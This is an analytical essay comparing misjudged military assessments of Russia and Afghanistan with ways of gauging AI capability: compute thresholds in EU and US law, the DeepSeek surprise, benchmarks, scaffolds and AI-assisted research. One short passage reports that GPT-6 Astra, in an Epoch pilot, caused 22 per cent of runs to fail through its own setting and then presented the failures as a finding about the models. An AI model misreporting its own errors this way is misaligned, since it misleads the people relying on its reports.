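Part of the disagreement is about who counts as an expert. Renz counts people with Russian language skills and a record of research on the subject, often from before 2014. Cohen and O'Brien's database is broader. It includes newspaper and magazine articles, and about 40 per cent of its think-tank publications come from two London institutes, RUSI and Chatham House. They name CNA, where Kofman then worked, as one of the places where experts were concentrated, but list no publications from it. Their evidence is therefore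 better for judging what readers of the public debate learned than what each specialist believed.

But the specialists' own words do not fully support Renz either. Cohen and O'Brien quote a January 2022 essay in which Kofman said that Russia could do "almost anything" militarily in Ukraine. He thought the open question was which operation could bring lasting political gains. Renz presents him as cautious, quoting him from the same period as doubting that a war would bring such gains and finding its course hard to predict. The two quotations are compatible. Some specialists were confident that Russia could win the first battles but cautious about whether it could control Ukraine afterward.

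### Did Russia abandon its doctrine?

Another defence is that analysts understood the Russian army, but its leaders did not let it fight as it had trained. Kofman and Dara Massicot, then a Russia specialist at RAND, discussed the failure with two generalists on a podcast, *What the Experts Got Wrong (and Right) About Russian Military Power* (2022). One of the generalists, Christopher Dougherty of CNAS, soon developed the argument in an article.

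O'Brien had compared the misjudgment of Russia with misjudgments of France before its defeat in 1940. Dougherty (2022), in *Strange Debacle*, replied that France lost partly because it stuck to a flawed doctrine, whereas Russia had abandoned its doctrine. He says that in their worst engagements, Russian commanders did not use battalion tactical groups and sent small units forward without enough infantry or artillery support. He recalls a war game years earlier in which Massicot identified command and logistics as limits on Russia's ability to carry out complex operations against NATO. He thinks the specialists' mistake was to assume that Russian leaders knew these limits and would plan a smaller war.

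Kofman traces the plan to the Putin government's assumption that Russian agents and a sudden advance would paralyse Ukraine's leaders, so that the army would face an occupation instead of a war. This explains why national guard and riot police led some columns, and why Russia divided its troops into five groupings, each with its own share of the air support. Foreign Affairs' *How Not to Invade a Nation* likewise argues that Russia knew the principles of a large campaign, such as putting the most important objective first, and violated all of them. Jeffrey Edmonds, a former National Security Council official writing in War on the Rocks, also blames these assumptions and the secrecy around the plan, but thinks they cannot account for the timid air force or the poor basic skills of many units.

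The forecasts are the strongest evidence against this defence. Before the war, analysts expected Russia to attack in several directions at once, and thought this would help it win by stretching Ukraine's defences. Afterwards, as Cohen and O'Brien point out, many of the same analysts called the wide attack a mistake. If it broke the most basic rules of Russian doctrine, people who had studied that doctrine should have noticed when they predicted it. Cohen and O'Brien also found no evidence that the Russian general staff had objected to the plan.

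The claim that Russia abandoned its doctrine also fits the ground war better than the air war. Kofman writes that Russian military thinkers had been too confident that precision strikes would shock an enemy into surrendering early in a war. Russia's opening missile strikes applied that idea and failed. Russia also followed its doctrine in using battalion tactical groups, which were designed for short local wars and were the wrong units for a long war in a country of Ukraine's size.

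Specialists also argue that the invasion could easily have succeeded. Russian airborne troops attacked Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, on the first day, and Ukrainian national guardsmen and regular units held them off until the next day. Cohen and O'Brien call this argument the "I was almost right" defence. They argue that even with the airport, a Russian column would have had to fight its way into a large, hostile city. Kofman thinks that some key battles were close and that different decisions by Ukraine's leaders could have changed the result. If he is right, it was reasonable in February 2022 to forecast that Russia would probably win, but not that it would certainly win within days.

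Dougherty defends assuming that an adversary is competent, on the grounds that overestimating an enemy wastes money while underestimating one risks catastrophe. This reasoning makes sense for a government planning its own defence, but it works less well for one deciding whether to arm another country, because overestimating the attacker can become a reason not to help. Ukraine, rather than the governments that relied on the forecast, would have suffered most of the harm from that error.

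### Numbers in a long war

As the war went on, counts of men and ammunition became better guides to its course. Kofman divides the fighting into phases and attributes much of each phase's outcome to how many troops each side had and how much artillery fire it could deliver.

| Phase | Troops | Artillery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donbas, spring and summer 2022 | Russia short of infantry; Ukraine mobilising | Russia ahead by about 12 to 1 | Slow Russian gains, at high cost |
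| Autumn 2022 | Ukraine ahead | Russian lead much reduced after Western deliveries | Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv and regained Kherson |
| Winter 2022–23 | Russia reinforced by a call-up of 300,000 men | Russia rationing shells in most places, but ahead by 5 to 1 for much of the battle for Bakhmut | Russia's wider offensive failed, but it took Bakhmut in May |
| Summer 2023 | Neither side had a decisive advantage | Roughly equal | Ukraine's offensive failed against prepared defences |

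Kofman argues that individual decisions and chance mattered most in the early battles, but that manpower, money and industrial capacity gradually become decisive in a long war. Analysts who had compared Russia's and Ukraine's resources in 2021 would have forecast the first month of the war badly but learned something useful about the third year.

Skill still mattered. Both armies had lost many of their best soldiers and struggled to coordinate large attacks. In 2023 a Ukrainian brigade usually attacked with two reinforced companies, supported by artillery. Western governments had trained and equipped nine new brigades for that summer's offensive, but more experienced units without Western equipment performed better. Analysts who relied on counts of newly delivered tanks would have been wrong again that summer, this time by overestimating Ukraine.

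By then, public opinion had made the opposite error. After Russia's early defeats, many observers decided that its army was rotten and close to collapse, according to RealClearWorld's *How Russia Recovered* (2025). Ukrainian offensives then failed, and Russia resumed its slow advance. Kofman (2024) found in *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023* that by 2023 Russian forces had become more flexible and effective in defence, although they suffered heavy losses in counterattacks. Dougherty had warned in June 2022 that observers would underestimate Russia's ability to hold ground. Ukraine's success near Kharkiv that September made him look too cautious, but its failed offensive of 2023 supported his warning. By October 2024 Russia held about 18 per cent of Ukraine, down from a peak of 27 per cent, according to The National Interest.

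### A paper army in Afghanistan

Six months before the invasion of Ukraine, Western governments misjudged an army they had built and paid for. In mid-2021 the US special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction (SIGAR) reported that the Afghan security forces had just over 300,000 soldiers and police. The Taliban, who by most estimates had far fewer fighters, took Kabul on 15 August after a campaign of a few months.

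The official strength of the Afghan forces was itself doubtful. SIGAR had warned for years about "ghost" soldiers, who existed only on the payroll so that commanders could collect their wages. Its head, John Sopko, also said that whenever the Afghan forces missed their targets, the US military changed the measures to make success easier to show, and eventually classified the measures. American advisers worked beside Afghan units for almost two decades. This gave the United States far better access to the Afghan army than to Russia's, but the access did not help much when the people reporting on progress were also responsible for achieving it.

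The Afghan collapse also had a cause that counting Afghan soldiers could not reveal. In a 2022 review, SIGAR identified the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors as the most important single factor. Afghan forces had relied on American air support, and on foreign contractors to keep their own aircraft flying. Much of the strength that analysts had credited to the Afghan army therefore came from the United States and was lost when it withdrew.

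## Computing power as a measure of AI capability, and the effect of software

Governments that regulate AI, like the analysts who assessed the Russian and Afghan armies, can count equipment far more easily than they can judge what people will achieve with it. The European Union and California impose legal duties on developers of AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China.

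### Why regulators chose compute

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three properties that make compute easier to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models. Compute is detectable because training a large model takes physical sites that draw a great deal of power, excludable because governments can stop a buyer from obtaining advanced chips, and quantifiable because anyone can state it as a number of operations. Algorithms are much harder to control and measure. A departing employee can carry one in his head, and improvements are usually measured by how much compute they save.

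Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of them, weighted by performance. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. His plan depends on inspectors having few places to visit.

Outsiders can estimate who has the chips from sales records, though not always accurately. Nvidia makes an estimated 90 per cent of the world's AI chips. CSIS's early 2025 report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that Singapore was the billing address for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in one financial year but the shipping destination for only 2 per cent. An analyst who relied on billing addresses would have overestimated the hardware shipped to Singapore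 by a factor of nine.

Infrared images can reveal a data centre by its heat, and its electricity use gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose a site draws 28 megawatts and each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts. The site then holds about 20,000 chips, which could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in sixty days. But the observer has to guess the chips' speed, and doesn't know whether they trained one large model or ten small ones, or answered customers' questions. Ansari adds that observers can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation by power use alone, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms. The method therefore shows roughly what a site could train, much as a count of tanks shows roughly what an army could send into battle.

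Regulators also like compute because developers know it early. A developer can test a model only once it exists, but must reserve the chips beforehand. The preamble to the EU's AI Act makes this point in a passage reproduced as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which says a developer should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Early knowledge also matters in California's law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which requires a yearly review of its definitions. The reviewers must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, and whether anyone else can verify it.

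Regulators get precise figures for computing power, but so far outsiders verify very little. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. Nvidia's H100 chip already contains counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and someone who controls the machine could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

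### The thresholds in late 2026

The EU's threshold has the widest reach. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as having systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk). The rules for such models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated this October). California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as LexBlog reports, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect a year later.

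| Rule | Training compute | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | In force | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
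| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's |
| US presidential order of October 2023 | More than 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | Report to the federal government |

A developer can challenge the EU presumption by using evidence about the model's capabilities to argue that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's law has no such exceptions, but it explicitly counts compute used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes towards the total.

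In a comparison of these laws, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold therefore covered about six times as many of these models as the 10²⁶ threshold.

The three largest models on that list were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and Anthropic's Mythos was not among them. Yet according to CSIS, Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, led the White House to consider reviewing new models before release. Its absence may mean only that Epoch AI had no good estimate of its training compute. Even so, anyone using the list to find the most worrying model in spring 2026 would have picked the wrong one.

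### Effective compute and a fixed threshold

Analysts who want to allow for better methods use a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is measured relative to the methods of a base year. If today's methods are five times as efficient as those of 2023, a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has the same effective compute as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023. Effective compute is compute × efficiency, which has the same form as capability = means × use, and a compute threshold measures only the compute.

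A fixed threshold therefore loses its meaning over time. Suppose that methods improve by a factor g every year, and that a certain capability needs C FLOP today. After t years it needs

C ÷ gᵗ

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years. A model with that capability, which would be at California's threshold today, will then be well below it and only just above the EU's.

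Epoch AI's older estimate, which CSIS used in 2025, was that the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls 3-fold a year. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the think tank CNAS, gives nearly the same rate, with the requirement halving about every eight months. Recent estimates vary much more. Barnett gives a range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table starts with a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

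| Yearly improvement in methods | FLOP needed after one year | FLOP needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 27 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

At the fastest rate, two years would bring the requirement below 10²³ FLOP, the much lower level at which the EU's basic rules for general-purpose models begin. Methods seem unlikely to improve that fast for that long, or for every capability. The simple division may also be wrong for small training runs. If much of the efficiency gain depends on scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues, a developer with little compute will not get all of it. But even the slowest rate in the table makes a threshold badly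 out of date within about two years, a short time for a legislature.

The 2025 CSIS report multiplies a threefold yearly improvement in methods by a 4.6-fold yearly growth in computing resources, which gives 13.8-fold yearly growth in effective compute. Compounding this over four years, it estimates that AI performance will be more than 36,000 times better at the end of 2028 than at the beginning of 2025. CSIS calls this estimate highly oversimplified, but the larger problem is that it treats effective compute as performance. A model with 36,000 times the effective compute will be better, but nobody knows how to measure whether it will be 36,000 times better.

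### Should the threshold rise or fall?

People who agree that the 10²⁵ threshold is out of date disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, partly because training compute for the leading models has doubled about every six months. Barnett says that if developers become able to train catastrophically dangerous models below a threshold, governments must lower it.

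Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Regulators who want to cover only the most advanced developers have to raise it as training runs grow, while those who want to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability have to lower it as methods improve. Suppose both start at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs double every six months, the threshold for the most advanced developers has to rise to 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two years. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the threshold for dangerous abilities has to fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ over the same period. The two would then differ by a factor of 144, so no single number could serve both purposes.

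Legislators have seen part of this problem. The AI Act's preamble describes the EU figure as an "initial" threshold that regulators should supplement with tests of capability. The Act also tells the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch a given ability, but more efficient hardware may be a reason to raise it, because it puts large training runs within reach of more developers. The Act has no formula for choosing between lowering and raising the threshold, and the July 2026 text still gives 10²⁵.

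California's yearly review is meant to keep the law's definition at the frontier of AI development, which will probably mean raising the compute threshold. Yet Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts he then appointed, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as update the number. SB 53 kept compute as its metric, but its opening section says that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may need another law.

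### Compute that training totals leave out

Early discussions of compute concentrated on pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. Pre-training compute is still important, but reinforcement learning and test-time compute now matter more than they did. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model practises tasks and the developer strengthens whatever leads to success. Test-time compute is what a model uses while it works on an answer.

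California's total includes reinforcement learning, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that none of the thresholds includes test-time compute. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in one attempt out of five. If a user runs it ten times and can recognise a correct answer, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. The model is much more useful to that user than to someone who runs it once, though its training compute is the same. Scaffolds can also add to a model's abilities after training has ended.

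Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, but that compute thresholds are still useful for picking out models that need closer inspection. Both can be true, because a fairly loose correlation between compute and capability is enough for a regulator if somebody then examines the models picked out. Counting all of a company's chips, rather than only those used for one training run, avoids part of the problem because it includes the chips that supply test-time compute.

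### The DeepSeek surprise

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its R1 model. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which had come out a little over four months earlier. A week later Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. US technology shares overall lost $1 trillion, according to RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*.

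Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's report that training V3, the model underlying R1, took 2,788,000 Nvidia H800 chip-hours, which about 2,000 chips could complete in 58 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. RUSI compares this cost with an estimated $78 million for an OpenAI model that it calls GPT-4o, though the estimate is really for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Investors had assumed that a competitive model needed far more computing power than DeepSeek reported, and that American companies faced less competition from China. Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, a collection of reactions from the Council on Foreign Relations that week, describes the fear that Nvidia and the whole American AI industry were overvalued.

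But the figure covered only the final run of pre-training. It left out hundreds of earlier experiments, the later stages of training and the cost of running the model for users. CSIS points out that DeepSeek's paper had been extremely clear about this. Many readers still took the figure as the cost of building a company that can make such a model.

High-Flyer owned far more equipment than one training run required. The Financial Times had reported that by mid-2022 the fund owned more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, then the most advanced in the world, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies owned that many. In early 2025 the consulting firm SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek also had 50,000 newer chips and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources, so its estimates are less certain than the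 2022 figures.

American officials had also misjudged which chips China could buy. When the US government restricted exports in October 2022, officials knew the rules would block Nvidia's A100 and its coming H100. They inferred that Chinese customers would have to use the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would take years to design a new chip that complied. Instead, Nvidia quickly modified its existing chips to exchange data with each other more slowly, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. Officials realised by December 2022 that the policy was not working as intended, but did not close the gap until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion of sales to China in the intervening year, though this includes some products that few people use for AI. The surprise of January 2025 therefore came partly from a mistake about hardware, and some of the evidence was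 in Nvidia's public accounts.

### What people could have known

*Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief that calls for more intelligence on foreign technology, reports that senior officials in the two most recent US administrations professed to be surprised by DeepSeek. It lists clues that anyone could have found. Chinese media had published glowing profiles of the company in 2023, the year it was founded, and SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek's abilities several times. DeepSeek's home city, Hangzhou, ran China's largest scheme of "computing vouchers", which repaid AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year for compute. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024.

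The Cipher Brief acknowledges that it has the benefit of hindsight. Chinese journalists presumably also praised many start-ups that failed, and DeepSeek's neighbours could get vouchers too. These clues pointed to an ambitious, well-funded company, but they were mostly evidence of its resources. DeepSeek's own papers, beginning with V2 in May 2024, were better evidence of its skill because they described its methods in great detail. Analysts needed technical training to judge them, just as American naval officers needed it to judge reports of a Japanese torpedo. What the intelligence agencies knew remains secret.

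Commentators soon split into two camps, which Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations called "downplayers" and "hypers". The downplayers thought DeepSeek had secretly used advanced chips it could not legally buy, while the hypers thought its methods had made the chip restrictions much less effective. The evidence supports part of each view. Researchers at American universities reproduced some of the results, so the methods were real. Many of the methods also suited chips that exchange data slowly, as the H800 does, which supports DeepSeek's account of how it trained V3. But this doesn't prove that DeepSeek used no other chips elsewhere.

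CSIS and Egan reply that DeepSeek's efficiency was in line with existing trends. On this view, some laboratory was bound to produce such a model for much less money at about that time, and the only surprise was that a Chinese one did. Egan adds that following a known approach is much cheaper than finding a new one.

The claim is plausible but difficult to check with the widely quoted figures. The estimated cost of GPT-4 is 14 times the reported cost of V3. At a threefold improvement a year, a 14-fold difference would take about 29 months to appear, but DeepSeek released V3 only about 21 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The two figures probably don't cover the same things, and both also depend on chip prices, so the comparison cannot show whether DeepSeek was on trend or far ahead of it.

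DeepSeek may also have learned from other companies' models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. OpenAI said it had indications that DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models. CSIS thinks the evidence is quite strong, because early DeepSeek models often told users that they were ChatGPT. Those claims are weaker evidence than they seem, since a model trained on web pages full of ChatGPT's answers might make them too. If OpenAI was right, DeepSeek's total left out some of the compute behind its model, because OpenAI had paid for it.

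Analysts disagree about whether the chip restrictions caused DeepSeek's efficiency. Sebastian Elbaum of the Council on Foreign Relations thought that limited hardware had probably pushed its engineers to find clever methods. CSIS objects that every leading AI company was already pursuing efficiency, and that High-Flyer had cared about it before the restrictions existed. Both can be right, since the shortage may have affected which methods the engineers looked for even if they would have pursued efficiency anyway.

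DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought that chips still mattered even with better methods. In July 2024 he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much compute for the same result. When millions of people tried the chatbot in January 2025, DeepSeek had long outages and stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it probably had too few chips to serve everyone.

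### Chips, months and open weights

In early 2025 CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, which put them some months behind. The comparison leaves out any unreleased models that companies kept for their own use.

A lag of a few months can look too short for a country with far fewer advanced chips, but the arithmetic of effective compute makes it less surprising. Suppose that two developers have equally good methods, that the first has four times as many chips as the second, and that effective compute grows 13.8-fold a year for both. The time the second needs to reach the first one's present level is

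ln 4 ÷ ln 13.8 ≈ 0.53 years

or a little over six months. Even a tenfold shortage of chips corresponds to only about ten and a half months. The fourfold case is roughly what SemiAnalysis's figure of 50,000 chips implies beside the 200,000 in xAI's Memphis data centre, then the largest in the world. When everyone is improving quickly, a large lead in hardware translates into a short lead in time. If progress slowed, the same shortage of chips would mean a longer delay.

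The calculation assumes that both sides divide their chips between training, experiments and customers in the same way, which is unlikely. It also measures how far one developer is behind the other, and a developer six months behind may never be the first to reach any new ability.

DeepSeek and some other developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run the models. That weakens the link between a country's chips and the AI models its people can use. Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A count of data centres may therefore be a fair guide to which countries can produce the next leading model, but a poor guide to who can use the last one. Serving many users still takes many chips, as DeepSeek found.

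### The case for counting compute

The best argument for a compute threshold is that it gives regulators an easy first screen. Few developers can afford to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, so regulators can focus on those few and leave thousands of small companies alone. The threshold does most harm if people assume that every model below it is safe, much as Israel's analysts in 1973 were reassured because Egypt lacked certain aircraft. The EU has some protection against this mistake because the Commission can act on models below the threshold, but only if its officials look for them.

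Compute also matters because developers need it to find better methods. DeepSeek used chips for hundreds of experiments before its final run. Egan lists the ability to run such experiments among the main advantages of a country with plenty of compute, and argues that the advantage compounds because better methods lead to better models and more experiments. Sebastian Mallaby described a dinner in January 2025 at which academic researchers were excited by DeepSeek because for two years they had had plenty of ideas for new approaches but no money to test them. An analyst who credits a company's success to its algorithms may therefore be indirectly crediting the chips used to test them.

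Methods spread faster than chips. Comparing two developers by compute alone is fair only if their methods are about equally good, and copying narrows the difference. DeepSeek published its methods, and American companies were soon adapting them for their own much larger data centres. This gave them no reason to buy fewer chips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that companies put their efficiency gains entirely into training smarter models. After DeepSeek's release, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to raise their spending on AI chips and data centres by nearly 50 per cent in 2025. An army can't usually copy a rival's training and command habits in a few weeks, so counting hardware may be a better guide to capability in AI than in war.

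This argument is weaker when companies keep their methods secret. According to CSIS, US companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's improvements independently but had not published them. An outsider who compares two companies by their chips will underestimate the one with a secret method.

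## How AI is used: organisational factors that chip counts and tests miss

Testing AI models directly seems to avoid the weakness of counting chips, since a developer's secret methods affect its models' answers. Most tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Developers present new models largely through benchmark scores. For example, OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, against 65.7 per cent for an earlier model, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

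Test scores are attractive because, like tank counts, they are precise and easy to compare and put in a table. They are a better proxy for capability than chip counts because they measure what a model does. But a score describes one version of a model, using one set of tools, on tasks that somebody could mark. The model's usefulness also depends on the organisation that uses it.

### One model with different tools

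In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used one fixed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the scaffold (the tools and control code around the model). The model started with a simple scaffold that let it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picked an earlier version of the scaffold, had the model change its code, and tested the result on programming tasks. It also kept some weaker versions in case a later round could build on them.

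After 80 rounds of changes to the scaffold, the score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On a second test covering several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes included better file-editing tools and a step for comparing several attempted solutions. Training compute stayed the same, so anyone who tested the model only with the first scaffold would have missed more than half of what it could do on SWE-bench. Some of the gain may be specific to these tests, because the system used test scores to choose which versions to develop. The first scaffold was also very basic, which left a lot of room for improvement.

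Scaffolds can also distort comparisons between models. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a test of interactive reasoning from the ARC Prize team, using an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. According to MindStudio, a company that sells software for building AI applications, OpenAI's launch chart compared this result with scores that older models got under less favourable conditions. If OpenAI's products normally preserve reasoning in this way, the adapter makes the test more realistic for Astra. But readers can't tell from the chart how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the adapter. The ARC Prize team still described the result as a genuine step change in interactive reasoning.

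### Benchmarks and real work

Epoch AI has tested whether high scores carry over to its own work. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff gave leading models tasks that they regularly do themselves, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They marked the results against the standard they expect of employees, with 100 per cent meaning that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65 per cent.

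Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65 per cent is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised the work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

A model can have a fairly good average score and still finish very few jobs. Suppose a report has to meet ten requirements, and a model has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score is 90 per cent, but it meets all ten only 35 per cent of the time. At 65 per cent per requirement, it would meet all ten about once in 75 attempts.

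Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard, not even the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index ranks models against one another, so a model can lead it and still fall short of what an employer would accept.

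The table compares GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. The index scores come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the figures for Terminal Bench, a test of long command-line tasks, come from MindStudio.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 164 |
| The index for software engineering only | 164 | 167 |
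| Terminal Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Epoch's own tasks, October | 65% | 65% |

The index did identify the two strongest models for Epoch's work in October, so it is useful for a first selection. But as with the US Army's scores for divisions, the ranking depends on how much weight each kind of task gets.

The result of a realistic test also depends on what its makers include. In November SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they call it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. Epoch's tasks reflect the work of one small research group, whose employees also set the standard. Neither test is wrong,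 but neither measures how well a model works in general.

The choice of tasks can also make models look worse than they are. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing such tasks makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do, but it lowers the average score. In a review of benchmarks that imitate paid work, Epoch describes another case, in which professionals wrote tasks and then used language models to help make them harder. It is unclear how closely the harder tasks still resemble the professionals' actual jobs.

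The results can also go out of date within months. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems can complete real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The best success rate rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose Fable 5 had the highest score.) Most projects still failed, but anyone still relying on the 2025 figure in July 2026 would have underestimated the best model's success rate by a factor of six.

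### Judgement in research

Developers turn chips into better models partly by choosing good experiments, a skill closer to force employment than to hardware. If one developer's researchers need half as many experiments as another's to reach the same result, they can do with 10,000 chips what the other's need 20,000 to do, and a chip count does not capture this advantage.

Research judgement is hard to measure with much precision because experts often disagree about what good judgement looks like. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 comparisons in which experienced AI safety researchers chose which of two research proposals they preferred. The researchers' first preferences had agreed with those of their colleagues only about half the time, though Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored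 60 per cent at its highest reasoning effort and 48 per cent at a low one, when guessing would give about 50.

Another approach is to measure people and models together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study compares two models on one task, so it can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

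Companies also have a figure that is much easier to collect, the amount of code their staff add to shared projects. In a July note, METR (2026) explains why this can exaggerate the gain. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person for the same function. It also makes it easy to write programs that nobody would have bothered with before, which may be worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code. Suppose a team produces four times as much code as it used to, half of it twice as long as necessary and the other half worth a tenth as much. Its useful output is then

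2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2

times what it was, a gain of 20 per cent.

Research also needs compute, so even a real gain in researchers' productivity speeds up progress by less than the gain itself, and more chips would still help. By the METR note's guess, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall speed of a company's research and development.

### An outside assessment of Anthropic

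METR has had the closest look so far at how much AI speeds up a developer's research. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on released and unreleased models (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

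METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. An analyst who followed only Anthropic's training compute would therefore have seen little sign of the acceleration.

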